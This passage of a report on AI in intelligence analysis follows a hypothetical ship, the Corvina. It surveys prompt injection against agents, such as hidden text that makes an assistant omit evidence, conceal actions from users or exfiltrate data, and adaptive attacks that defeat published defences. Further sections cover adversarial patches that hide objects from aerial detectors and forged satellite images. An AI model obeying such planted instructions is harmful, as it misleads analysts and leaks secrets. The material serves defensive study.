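
When three tools were corrupted, the models gave the planted answer in 39–61% of cases without the check and in at most 8% with it. A simple fixed rule used the check at least as well as the models did until three tools were corrupted.

When the models accepted a planted answer, 95% of their explanations cited the number of tools that agreed, which suggests that they were counting tools. They also handled disagreement among uncorrupted tools badly. On 300 records with such disagreement, one model abstained 63% of the time, although the Dawid–Skene method got at least 99% right.

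Estimating the tools' reliability could make the results worse. When two tools were persistently corrupted, the Dawid–Skene method rated both as almost perfectly reliable. As a result, an earlier version of Zhang's system often discarded the right answer before the check could test it. Giving the tools equal weight kept the right answer among the candidates 99.5% of the time.

#### When the check is wrong

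In the main experiment, the check alone would have scored 1.00 in every column, so adding the tools could only lower the score. Zhang therefore made the check less reliable by mislabelling 5–30% of its reference examples, which reduced its own accuracy to between 0.90 and 0.59.

With at most one corrupted tool, the system then did about as badly as the check and sometimes overruled four correct tools, while a simpler system that treated the check as a fifth voter scored at least 0.98. With three corrupted tools, language models that used the check to test answers did better, scoring 0.52–0.81 compared with 0.07–0.27 for the system with a fifth voter. The better design depends on how many tools are corrupted, which the user doesn't know.

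Zhang concludes that verification moves trust from the tools to the check, so the check needs its own testing and protection. An adversary who knows which check a service relies on will try to corrupt that check instead of the tools. Zhang's experiment did not use adaptive corruption, so it does not show how well the system would resist such an attack.

#### From network traffic to intelligence

The scores themselves don't carry over to intelligence analysis. The network traffic came from a laboratory in 2017, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters. Network attacks also recur thousands of times, so defenders can collect labelled examples. No intelligence service has 20,000 confirmed cases of hidden missile parts. A service may not learn the truth about the *Corvina* for years, if ever, so it would struggle to measure how often a check was wrong.

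The *Corvina*'s owner also differs from Zhang's adversary, who falsified what the tools reported but could not change the traffic. The owner can put real pumps on the deck and leave the vision model alone. Zhang acknowledges that an attacker who altered the traffic could mislead both the tools and the check.

The design is still useful. A service should keep at least one line of evidence that the suspected deceiver can't reach, and use it to test a conclusion instead of counting it as another vote. For the *Corvina*, that could be the supposed buyer's order book or the port's record of what each crate weighed. A ship-tracking record would count only if someone other than the crew had established the ship's position. The service should also keep this evidence separate from any summary of the other sources. In one of Zhang's pilot tests, a model that saw a combined probability calculated from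 the tools' answers followed the corrupted majority almost every time.

### Does a second AI model count as a second source?

Asking several AI models is much easier than finding new evidence, but models that all read the same six pages about the *Corvina* share a source, whichever companies built them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about agents that share a document collection or a tool. A second model can still catch a mistake in the first one's reasoning, unless it makes the same mistake.

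Models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

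Comparing models' shared errors with random choice can overstate how closely their failures are linked, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in 38 models, including GPT-5.6. Shared errors still exceeded chance by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The excess was 0.17 for pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. This suggests that a service could choose models that fail together less often, but it would have to test them, because models from different companies can still make the same errors.

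Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how such correlations affect a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula Bara used, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that figure above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent models with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

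In each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel, the two models came from different companies. Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than a simple vote on the main dataset. Groups of human judges were worth about twice as many independent votes as the models. However, Kohli scored answers against the majority view of 100 people, and some questions were ambiguous, so part of what Kohli counts as shared error may be reasonable disagreement with that majority.

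*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports the test closest to intelligence work. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions on subjects including geopolitics, economics and technology. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. By the same formula, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

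That calculation probably overestimates the problem, because two forecasters who both sensibly give an event a 10% chance will make the same large error if it happens, even if they reasoned separately. Spiro suggests several possible causes of the correlation, including shared training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architecture, but does not test which matters most. If shared training data is a major cause, the same planted pages could mislead several companies' models.

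Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their wrong answers tend to differ. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve problems separately. In one test, a single model produced 12 candidate answers to each of 30 difficult competition mathematics problems. The candidate that matched the four models' most common answer was right for 57% of the problems, the best possible score because the other problems had no right answer among the candidates. The most common of the 12 candidates was right for 37%. All four models gave the same wrong answer to 0.4% of problems on a larger mathematics test, 3% on a graduate science test and 14.3% on a test of broad knowledge.

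Questions of law seem closer to the last of these. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right.

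A second model is therefore a reasonable check on whether the crates' listed weights add up, but a much weaker one on whether the *Corvina* is carrying pumps. None of these studies involved an adversary, who could choose a lie that several models are already likely to accept. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models are more likely to adopt an outside error if it was already among their candidate answers. Consulting more models may then increase the analyst's confidence without reducing the chance of deception.

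### Recording ownership, origin and access

To use the arithmetic of common control, an analyst needs to know how the sources are connected. A service could record three things about each source: who owns or employs it, where its claim originated, and who could have influenced what it saw or said. For the *Corvina*, the record might look like this:

| Source | Owner or employer | Origin of the claim | Who could have influenced it |
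|---|---|---|---|
| Trade article | Independent publisher | Shipowner's press release | Shipowner |
| Satellite image | Satellite company | View of the deck | Shipowner, who arranged the deck cargo |
| Tapped call | The service's own intercept | Ship's captain | Shipowner, if he knows about the tap |
| Port clerk | Port authority | Saw armed guards | Nobody found after checks |
| Dockworker | Cargo-handling firm | Saw the crates opened | Not yet checked |

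The five sources look independent because they have different owners and their claims have different origins. But the last column shows that the shipowner could have arranged the first three. An analyst can treat those three as a group he may control and estimate the chance that he staged them all. The dockworker's entry also matters, because "not yet checked" is very different from "nobody found".

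*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a strict rule for AI agents that store information. The software traces each item back to its original sources, R. It treats items u and v as independent only if both sets of sources are known and have nothing in common:

R_u ≠ ∅, R_v ≠ ∅ and R_u ∩ R_v = ∅

If analysts count sources by origin, five rewritten versions of one press release count as one source, and an item with no known origin can't confirm anything. An intelligence service could apply the same test to sources' ownership and access to information. Recording each report's origin would have shown how heavily the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants depended on one defector, codenamed Curveball.

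US agencies could record these three connections in the source descriptor, a short account of the source that is already part of the citations ICD 206 requires. The directive also tells agencies to report new types of source that don't fit its citation format, so that officials can consider issuing a standard for them. That procedure might help with sources such as AI-written summaries, which are often several steps removed from their original sources.

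Software should group related reports before a language model reads them, because the models in Metales and colleagues' experiment gave either no weight or too much weight to notes about shared sources. It should keep every report available, though, since a second account from the same origin may contain a new detail. A program can then calculate how the answer changes if the chance that the sources are under common control is 1%, 5% or 20%, and show the analyst the results.

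The record will never be complete. Bara points out that two reports with different recorded origins may still share a cause that nobody noted, and that people who want to appear independent may lie about where they got their information. Each entry should therefore state who checked the connection, when, and what they examined. For example, a company register might show that two websites have different owners but not that the shipowner pays both editors.

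Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether reports come from separate sources. Two agencies may be receiving reports from the same person under different codenames, and neither will want to reveal the name to the other. Bara describes it as an open problem to prove that reports have separate origins without disclosing those origins. In the meantime, a small office with access to both agencies' files could compare the names and tell analysts only whether they match.

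## Instructions hidden in collected material

Even when a service knows who controls each source, the material its AI systems read can change what they do. The hidden line in the *Corvina*'s port notice, an instruction for AI systems to leave out sanctions records, is an example of prompt injection. An injected instruction can make a model omit evidence, reach the attacker's chosen conclusion or take an action such as sending a file.

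### Why models confuse evidence with instructions

*AutoPI* (2026) writes a model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the developer's standing instructions, u is the user's request and d is the material to work on, such as documents and search results. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as evidence. But software joins the three parts into one sequence, and any label marking where the evidence begins is just more text in it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) points out that the model computes each new token from the whole sequence.

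Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted visitors' entries into database commands, so an attacker could type a command into a box meant for a name. Programmers solved this by setting the structure of the command before inserting the entry. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* why the same fix doesn't work inside a language model. Ordinary language lacks the strict grammar that separates commands from data in a database language. For example, if an analyst intercepts a letter telling a captain to "submit the cargo list by Friday", those words are evidence to the analyst even though they are an instruction to the captain.

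### Why intelligence services are exposed

A company can reduce the risk by letting its AI assistant read only files from people it trusts, but an intelligence service can't, because it most wants to read material from its adversaries, including captured hard drives, intercepted emails and propaganda sites. An adversary who expects a laptop to be captured could put hidden instructions in every document on it, and the service would bring them inside its own defences when it loaded the files.

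The user may see no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. Similarly, if hidden text made an assistant omit the sanctions records from a report on the *Corvina*, the analyst might not notice.

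Opening the cited page may not reveal the hidden instructions either. Luo and colleagues cite a large survey of real web pages in which most injected text was invisible to human readers. They also warn that a website could show one version of a page to AI agents and another to people. A service should therefore keep the exact copy that its agent read, and compare the text its software extracted with the text the page displays.

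Attackers can also use injection to steal secrets. In another experiment that Luo and colleagues cite, instructions hidden on a website made an agent with search tools retrieve confidential company data and send it to the attacker's server.

### Why a detector for injections misses false documents

A false document with no instructions in it works by persuasion, so a program that looks for commands will miss it. In their experiment with fictitious products, Luo and colleagues used a language model to discard any page that tried to command an AI system. It caught every page with an injected instruction, which reduced that attack's success rate from 3.1% to zero, and it discarded no honest pages. But it flagged none of the pages that promoted an invented measure of quality, and that attack still succeeded in 20% of runs.

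The injected instruction in this test was a single sentence that was not written to evade the detector, so perfect detection was easy to achieve. The detector also increased token use per run by about 69%.

Fact-checking misses injected instructions because they make no claim to check. An intelligence service needs to screen collected material for both false claims and injected instructions, because passing one check doesn't show that the material is free of the other attack.

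### Defences that rely on the model

Most defences try to stop the model from following injected instructions. The simplest are input classifiers, separate models that screen material for suspicious text. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* says Gemini may answer from only part of the material, or from none of it, if it detects suspicious activity. Leaving material out is reasonable for personal email but risky in intelligence work. If a screen discards whole documents, the shipowner could get the dockworker's true report thrown out by posting a crude injection below it on a forum.

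Developers also train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and both above anything in a document. A related method, StruQ, trains a model to follow only instructions that arrive in a designated part of the input. Such training needs no extra software when the model is in use, but the model can still misjudge which part of the input a sentence belongs to.

A third approach, marking, leaves the model unchanged and adds cues to its input. Spotlighting marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted text, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the documents. Both are easy to implement and can be used with any model, but they depend on the model following the cues.

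#### The Attacker Moves Second

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

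An automated attacker proposed a piece of text, tested it on the defended system, kept the most promising versions and tried again. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the tests, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. These are the results for the other ten:

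| Approach | Defence | Result of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marking text or repeating the request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% success |
| Training | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% success |
| Input classifier | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% success |
| Input classifier | PIGuard | 71% success |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95% success |
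| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

By contrast, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two methods in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tests differed between defences, so the table can't show which defence is best. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and could try again after each failure, while an adversary who plants a document on a laptop may get only one attempt. But that adversary may be able to practise on the same commercial model that the service uses.

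Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also reject a lot of legitimate text. MELON compares the model's actions instead of classifying the text. It runs the model once with the user's request and again with a neutral request to summarise the material. If both runs take the same action, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. Attackers who knew how MELON works wrote instructions that took effect only in the first run.

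A defence can also have a low attack success rate and still be useless. *MINE* (2026) reports an adaptive test in which MELON and another defence kept the attack success rate low only by discarding the evidence, and the share of questions answered correctly fell to 9.8% and 6.2%. *MINE* proposes removing the suspicious passage and keeping the surrounding text, which suits intelligence work better.

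### Injection rates in 2026

Newer models resist injection much better than those in the 2025 tests, but published attack success rates depend heavily on the attacker and the task. In a public competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid this from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

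Even the most resistant model failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks that succeeded against it also worked on every other model, between 44% and 81% of the time. An adversary who doesn't know which model a service uses could therefore develop attacks on the most resistant one available. The contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they needed it to take, so their success rates are probably higher than an outsider's would be.

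Repeated attempts can also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

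By July, Anthropic was reporting no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

Progress has been less steady than those figures suggest. In a June system card, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. Buyers should therefore look for results on tasks like their own instead of relying on the headline figure.

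The best evidence on strong attackers comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together to find injections, sharing notes and building on one another's best attempts. The target model had to make one specific tool call that had nothing to do with the user's request. The figures are the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the agents succeeded:

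| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Strongest attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97 | 99 | 99 |

The weaker attacker was Gemini 3.8 Flash and the strongest was Gemini 4 Argon. A test with only Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker would have made Gemini 4 Argon look immune. Attackers will improve as public models improve, and a state adversary could make far more than 320 attempts.

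Most of the requested actions were harmless, so a model that refuses only dangerous requests would do worse here than on other benchmarks. That makes the test more relevant to intelligence analysis, because leaving a paragraph out of a report doesn't look dangerous either. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around the Gemini models, so a finished product should do better.

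The last three models in the table have open weights, which lets an agency run them on its own computers, without showing its questions to a supplier, and scan them for backdoors. On this evidence they are also the easiest to hijack, so an agency that uses them to read hostile documents needs protection outside the model.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some newer designs assume that a model will sometimes obey injected text, and limit what can happen when it does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes the basic pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted material directly, while a second model reads that material but can't call tools.

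CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds labels and rules that control where each piece of data may go. Suppose an analyst asks it to find the *Corvina*'s departure date in the latest port notice and email it to the shipping desk:

1. The planning model reads the request and a list of available tools, but none of the collected material. It writes a short program that fetches the notice, extracts the date, looks up the desk's address in the staff directory and sends the email.
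2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the notice and labels the text with its origin and with who may read it.
3. The reading model receives the notice and returns a date. Hidden text might tell it to email the service's files to a stranger, but it has no email tool.
4. The interpreter stores the date with the notice's labels attached. The planning model doesn't see the notice, so nothing in it can add a step to the program.
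5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and the contents against the service's rules. The address came from the staff directory and the desk may read public notices, so the email goes out. If the address had come from the notice, the rules could block the email or require the analyst's approval.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks such as managing email and making payments. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for a system without a defence, and none of the injection attacks it is meant to stop succeeded. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended system.

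AgentDojo uses a fixed set of attacks, and *The Attacker Moves Second* warns against trusting a result of zero successful attacks on such a test. The better reason to trust CaMeL is its design. However persuasive the hidden text is, the model that reads it has no tools to misuse, and the interpreter still applies its rules.

Adaptive tests of such designs are still rare. Narisetty and colleagues ran one on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack, which targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules, succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the agent was a small model, the researchers wrote just one adaptive attack, and stronger attacks might do better. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

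#### The problem with fixed plans

The steps for handling an email request are obvious in advance, but the steps for answering "What is the *Corvina* carrying?" depend on what the collected material says. The port notice might name a crane company whose bookings are worth checking, and a planner that never reads the notice can't include that step. *Twin Agent* (2026) identifies this as the main drawback of planning first. Luo and colleagues argue that for research agents, plan-first designs can protect actions like sending a report, but not the direction of the research.

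*SPA* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the planner writes the whole plan before any tool runs and never receives the results. This stops an adversary from influencing the plan through error messages or repeated revisions, but it also prevents the system from following a lead. An intermediate design would let the reading model choose the next step from a fixed list, such as checking crane bookings, the buyer's orders or the ship's previous voyages. Whoever wrote the notice could influence which check came next, but could not add a new check or cancel any the service required.

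#### Labels, approvals and leaks

Separating trusted instructions from untrusted material works only if the text is labeled correctly. These systems normally trust whatever the user types, so if an analyst pastes a paragraph from a captured document into a request, the system treats any instructions in it as the analyst's own. Narisetty and colleagues say that every system they surveyed under-specifies how labels are assigned. Software for analysts should therefore have a separate box for pasted material and treat everything in it as untrusted.

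Some tasks require acting on untrusted text, such as adding a calendar entry for a meeting proposed in an email. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests tend to approve them without much thought.

Information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, including one in which an attacker triggers an error. If a program stops only when a secret value meets some condition, anyone who can see whether it stopped learns something about the secret.

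### Slanted summaries

If the labels and rules are correct, separation can guarantee that untrusted text won't cause a forbidden action, but not that the text a model writes is accurate. Hidden text in the port notice could make the reading model return the wrong departure date, which the interpreter would then send to the right desk. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) counts this kind of corrupted value as a successful injection. CaMeL's developers explicitly say that it isn't designed to prevent misleading summaries.

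This gap is serious because intelligence services mostly want text from these systems. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested injections meant to alter the compliance documents a model writes. They succeeded 10.7% of the time on average with Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% with GPT-4o and more than 83% with three small open models. Attempts to make GPT-4o falsify content succeeded every time. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed 5% of the instructions to suppress information and none of those to override its task, so some of the other attacks must have succeeded considerably more than 10.7% of the time.

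A service can limit the damage by separating the documents from one another as well as from the tools. If one copy of the model reads only the port notice and another reads only the sanctions records, hidden text in the notice can't make the second copy leave anything out. Where it can, the system should pass on dates, names and short answers in a fixed format, because a free-form summary could carry the hidden instruction to the model that writes the final report. That model should also receive a list of every document the system read, so that ordinary software can check whether the report left one out.

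These measures protect the rest of the report from the notice, but not the summary of the notice. The adversary wrote the notice and can influence how a model summarises it, either by hiding an instruction in it or by choosing what to mention. When a judgment depends on one hostile document, an analyst needs to read the original, including any hidden text.

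## Forged images and false sensor signals

A picture or a radio signal can mislead an AI system without containing any text. The *Corvina*'s owner could change the scene that a satellite photographs, forge the picture, or transmit a false position, and each needs a different defence. If crates of real pumps stand on the deck, the picture is genuine and a forgery detector has nothing to find. Another photograph of the same place may expose a forged picture. Analysts can check a transmitted position against a radar image of the area.

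### Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns

Decoys and camouflage are the oldest ways to change a scene. A dummy missile launcher or a tarpaulin over crates fools both people and software. An adversarial pattern targets only the software. A pattern on the roof of a car looks like a garish poster to a person, but it may cause a vision model to miss the car.

A detector is a vision model that finds objects. It gives each region of an image a score between 0 and 1 and reports the regions that score above a threshold, often 0.5. The score depends on many pixels, so small changes to them add up. Suppose a car scores 0.9, which is a log-odds of 2.2. If an attacker recolours 10,000 pixels and each change lowers the log-odds by 0.0003, the log-odds falls by 3, to −0.8, and the score drops to 0.31, below the 0.5 threshold. Real detectors don't simply add up the effects of individual pixels, but they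 behave roughly like this when the changes are small.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) used this principle to design patterns for hiding cars. They began with random colours, pasted the pattern onto the cars in hundreds of aerial photographs, and adjusted it step by step to lower

L(P) = (highest score in the image) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

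where P is the pattern, NPS measures how far its colours are from those a printer can produce, and TV measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. They also varied the pattern's size, angle and brightness at random, so that it would work in more than one photograph.

This method requires full access to the detector, but an attacker who sees only its results can search for an effective attack by trial and error. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) placed small squares of plain colour on images of aircraft and kept the positions and colours that lowered the detector's scores most. They report that the squares also worked under real imaging conditions.

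### From simulation to printed patterns

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) noted that researchers had tested most early attacks on aerial imagery only digitally, by pasting patterns into existing pictures. In digital tests for *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), Woo and Lee's patterns reduced a car detector's accuracy score from 56% to 4–11%. But random patterns of the same size reduced it to 20–40%, so much of the damage came from putting anything on or around the cars.

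Physical trials have had mixed results. Du and colleagues printed their patterns, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from heights of 40 and 60 metres. The detector's average score fell by 25–80%, depending on the car, the light and the position of the pattern. A score of 0.9 would fall to between about 0.18 and 0.67, and at the upper end the detector would still report the car. The researchers had full knowledge of the detector and designed the patterns using photographs of the same street and car park. They didn't film the cars with random patterns for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the design.

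Woo and Lee's physical results are the same figures that Du and colleagues reported, and the table presenting them cites that earlier paper. A reader who counted the two papers as separate trials would make the mistake of circular reporting.

Printed patterns meant to fool object detectors failed in a field trial by the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) put patterns up to 1.2 metres wide on a Jeep and along its route in the Californian desert, and filmed it with a drone, mostly from about 120 metres. The larger patterns had reduced one detector's accuracy score from 0.45 to zero in digital tests, but the researchers found no frame in the 22 videos in which a printed pattern worked.

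The same prints did confuse the detectors in close-up phone photographs, so the researchers suspect that scale was the main problem. In one digital test, shrinking a pattern by about 10% removed its effect, and the scale changed far more between the digital tests and the desert trial. On satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels, a pattern 160 pixels wide would cover 48 metres of ground. Du and colleagues designed their patterns for the places and heights at which they filmed, which probably explains part of the difference between the two trials.

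*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured how quickly an adversarial decal loses its effect as the camera gets higher. In simulation, a two-metre decal fooled a pixel-labelling model 69% of the time from 19–30 metres, but only 4% of the time from 50–63 metres. With models that draw boxes around vehicles, between half and nine tenths of the apparent successes would have occurred with any object of that size, whatever its design.

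They then printed the decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulation. The decal failed in all 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or about 13%. The simulated rate from nearly overhead was 12%, so the trial can't show whether printing the decal made it less effective.

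None of these physical trials used a satellite. In an image with 30-centimetre pixels, a two-metre decal is less than seven pixels wide, which leaves little room for a design. But a 20-metre-wide pattern across the hatch covers of a ship like the *Corvina* would span about 67 pixels. These studies didn't test anything that large, so they don't rule out such an attack on a ship detector.

For now, the owner would probably do better with real crates or a tarpaulin, which don't require knowing the service's model. If a pattern did work, though, human reviewers might not notice. Maven's analysts validate the objects that a model has marked, so this check doesn't cover objects the model misses. A service can reduce this risk by having people search a random sample of the images in which the model found nothing. It can also compare optical images with radar, which a pattern of coloured ink should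 hardly affect.

### Synthetic satellite images

The first synthetic satellite images came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and another classifies images as real or generated. In 2021 geographers led by Bo Zhao at the University of Washington used a GAN to redraw neighbourhoods of Tacoma in the visual style of Seattle and Beijing. Newer forgeries mostly come from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains.

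Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, describe the datasets that researchers have used to train detectors of such fakes. One contains a million GAN images and another has 500,000 from diffusion models, but many of the fakes have blurred textures or repeated patterns. The researchers, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, built a smaller and harder set with eight recent generators and six collections of real images. They trained five detectors on part of it and tested them on familiar and unfamiliar material:

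| Detector | Accuracy: familiar material | Accuracy: new generators | Accuracy: new generators and new real sources | Real images wrongly flagged in the last test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 18% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 7% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 46% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 32% |

The last two columns matter most for intelligence work, where images come from many sensors and suppliers process them differently. Co-Spy flagged almost half of the real images from unfamiliar sources as fake. DINOv3-sup raised the fewest false alarms but missed 28% of the fakes. If one image in 1,000 were forged, only about 1% of the images DINOv3-sup flagged would be forgeries.

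Detectors tend to learn the traces of particular generators. *TerraDiT* (2026) reports that a tiny neural network scored 93–99% at picking out one generator's satellite images after training on that generator's output. But the survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that detectors trained on GAN images often miss those from diffusion models, and that retraining them on one diffusion model doesn't prepare them for all the others. Accuracy on small pictures of everyday objects also fell in *GenSyn10* (2026), from 97–99.9% on known generators to 79–96% on an unfamiliar one.

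*When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports better results for a detector trained on a single GAN, which averaged 97.3% across a benchmark of other generators. The benchmark used general images, though, and the Oak Ridge results suggest that satellite images from new sensors are harder.

The *Corvina*'s owner could add crates to the deck in a genuine picture rather than generate a whole one. Software that looks for altered regions also struggles with unfamiliar edits. One program, TruFor, scored 0.95 out of 1 on the kind of edits it was trained on, but 0.27 on Arndt and colleagues' images. Training on their images raised the lower score to 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture were among the hardest edits to find, probably because the copy has the same lighting and grain as its surroundings.

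### Fake satellite images in the Iran war

In March 2026 the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that it said Iran had destroyed. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026), an AFP report, describes how researchers identified the picture as an AI-altered Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, taken the year before. A row of cars stood in identical positions in the original and the fake. The altered picture drew millions of views on social media in several languages.

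The claim may have been partly true. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war*, the Financial Times found that real images from the satellite company Planet Labs showed damage to the American system. An analyst who exposes a forgery should stop counting it as evidence, but shouldn't conclude that the event never happened.

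Another image was forged to look as if American and Israeli jets had bombed the painted outline of an aircraft while Iran kept its real planes elsewhere. The coordinates printed on it were gibberish, and AFP found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. The watermark is strong evidence that Google's AI was involved. A missing watermark is only weak evidence that an image is authentic, because a forger can use another company's generator.

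These fakes were among many. The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated videos and images about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Investigators also reported fake satellite images from the war in Ukraine and the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan.

Checking a suspect image against an independent one worked well when one was available. When pictures of a burning airport terminal in Niger circulated online, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help confirm that they were fake. But during the Iran war, Planet Labs extended its delay on high-resolution images of the region from four days to two weeks, and Vantor withheld images of US and allied bases. Governments with their own satellites could still check a picture the same day, but independent analysts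 often could not, and a service that relies on their work would have the same limitation.

The spread of fakes also makes genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Alimardani and Rigot (2026), in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, argue that generative AI gives every side in a war a way to cast doubt on documented events. A detector that flags real photographs as fake would help them do this. Before an intelligence service discards a photograph that a detector has flagged, it should try to find the original file and the photographer.

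### What a signed photograph proves

A trusted supplier can pass on a picture without knowing where it came from. The Decoder reports that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* removed several very likely AI-generated pictures from its coverage of Iran. They had come from the agency SalamPix and reached German image databases through a French one. An Iranian photographer admitted supplying pictures from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling them as such.

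Content Credentials are meant to record this kind of history in the file itself. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and use the same kind of hashes and signatures as signed datasets. In a camera that supports the standard, the process works like this:

1. The camera takes the picture and computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the image data.
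2. It gathers details such as the time, the camera model and sometimes the location, and lists their hashes with that of the image in a record called a claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key stored in the camera. A certificate shows who vouches for that key.
4. It attaches the claim, the details, the signature and the certificate to the picture.
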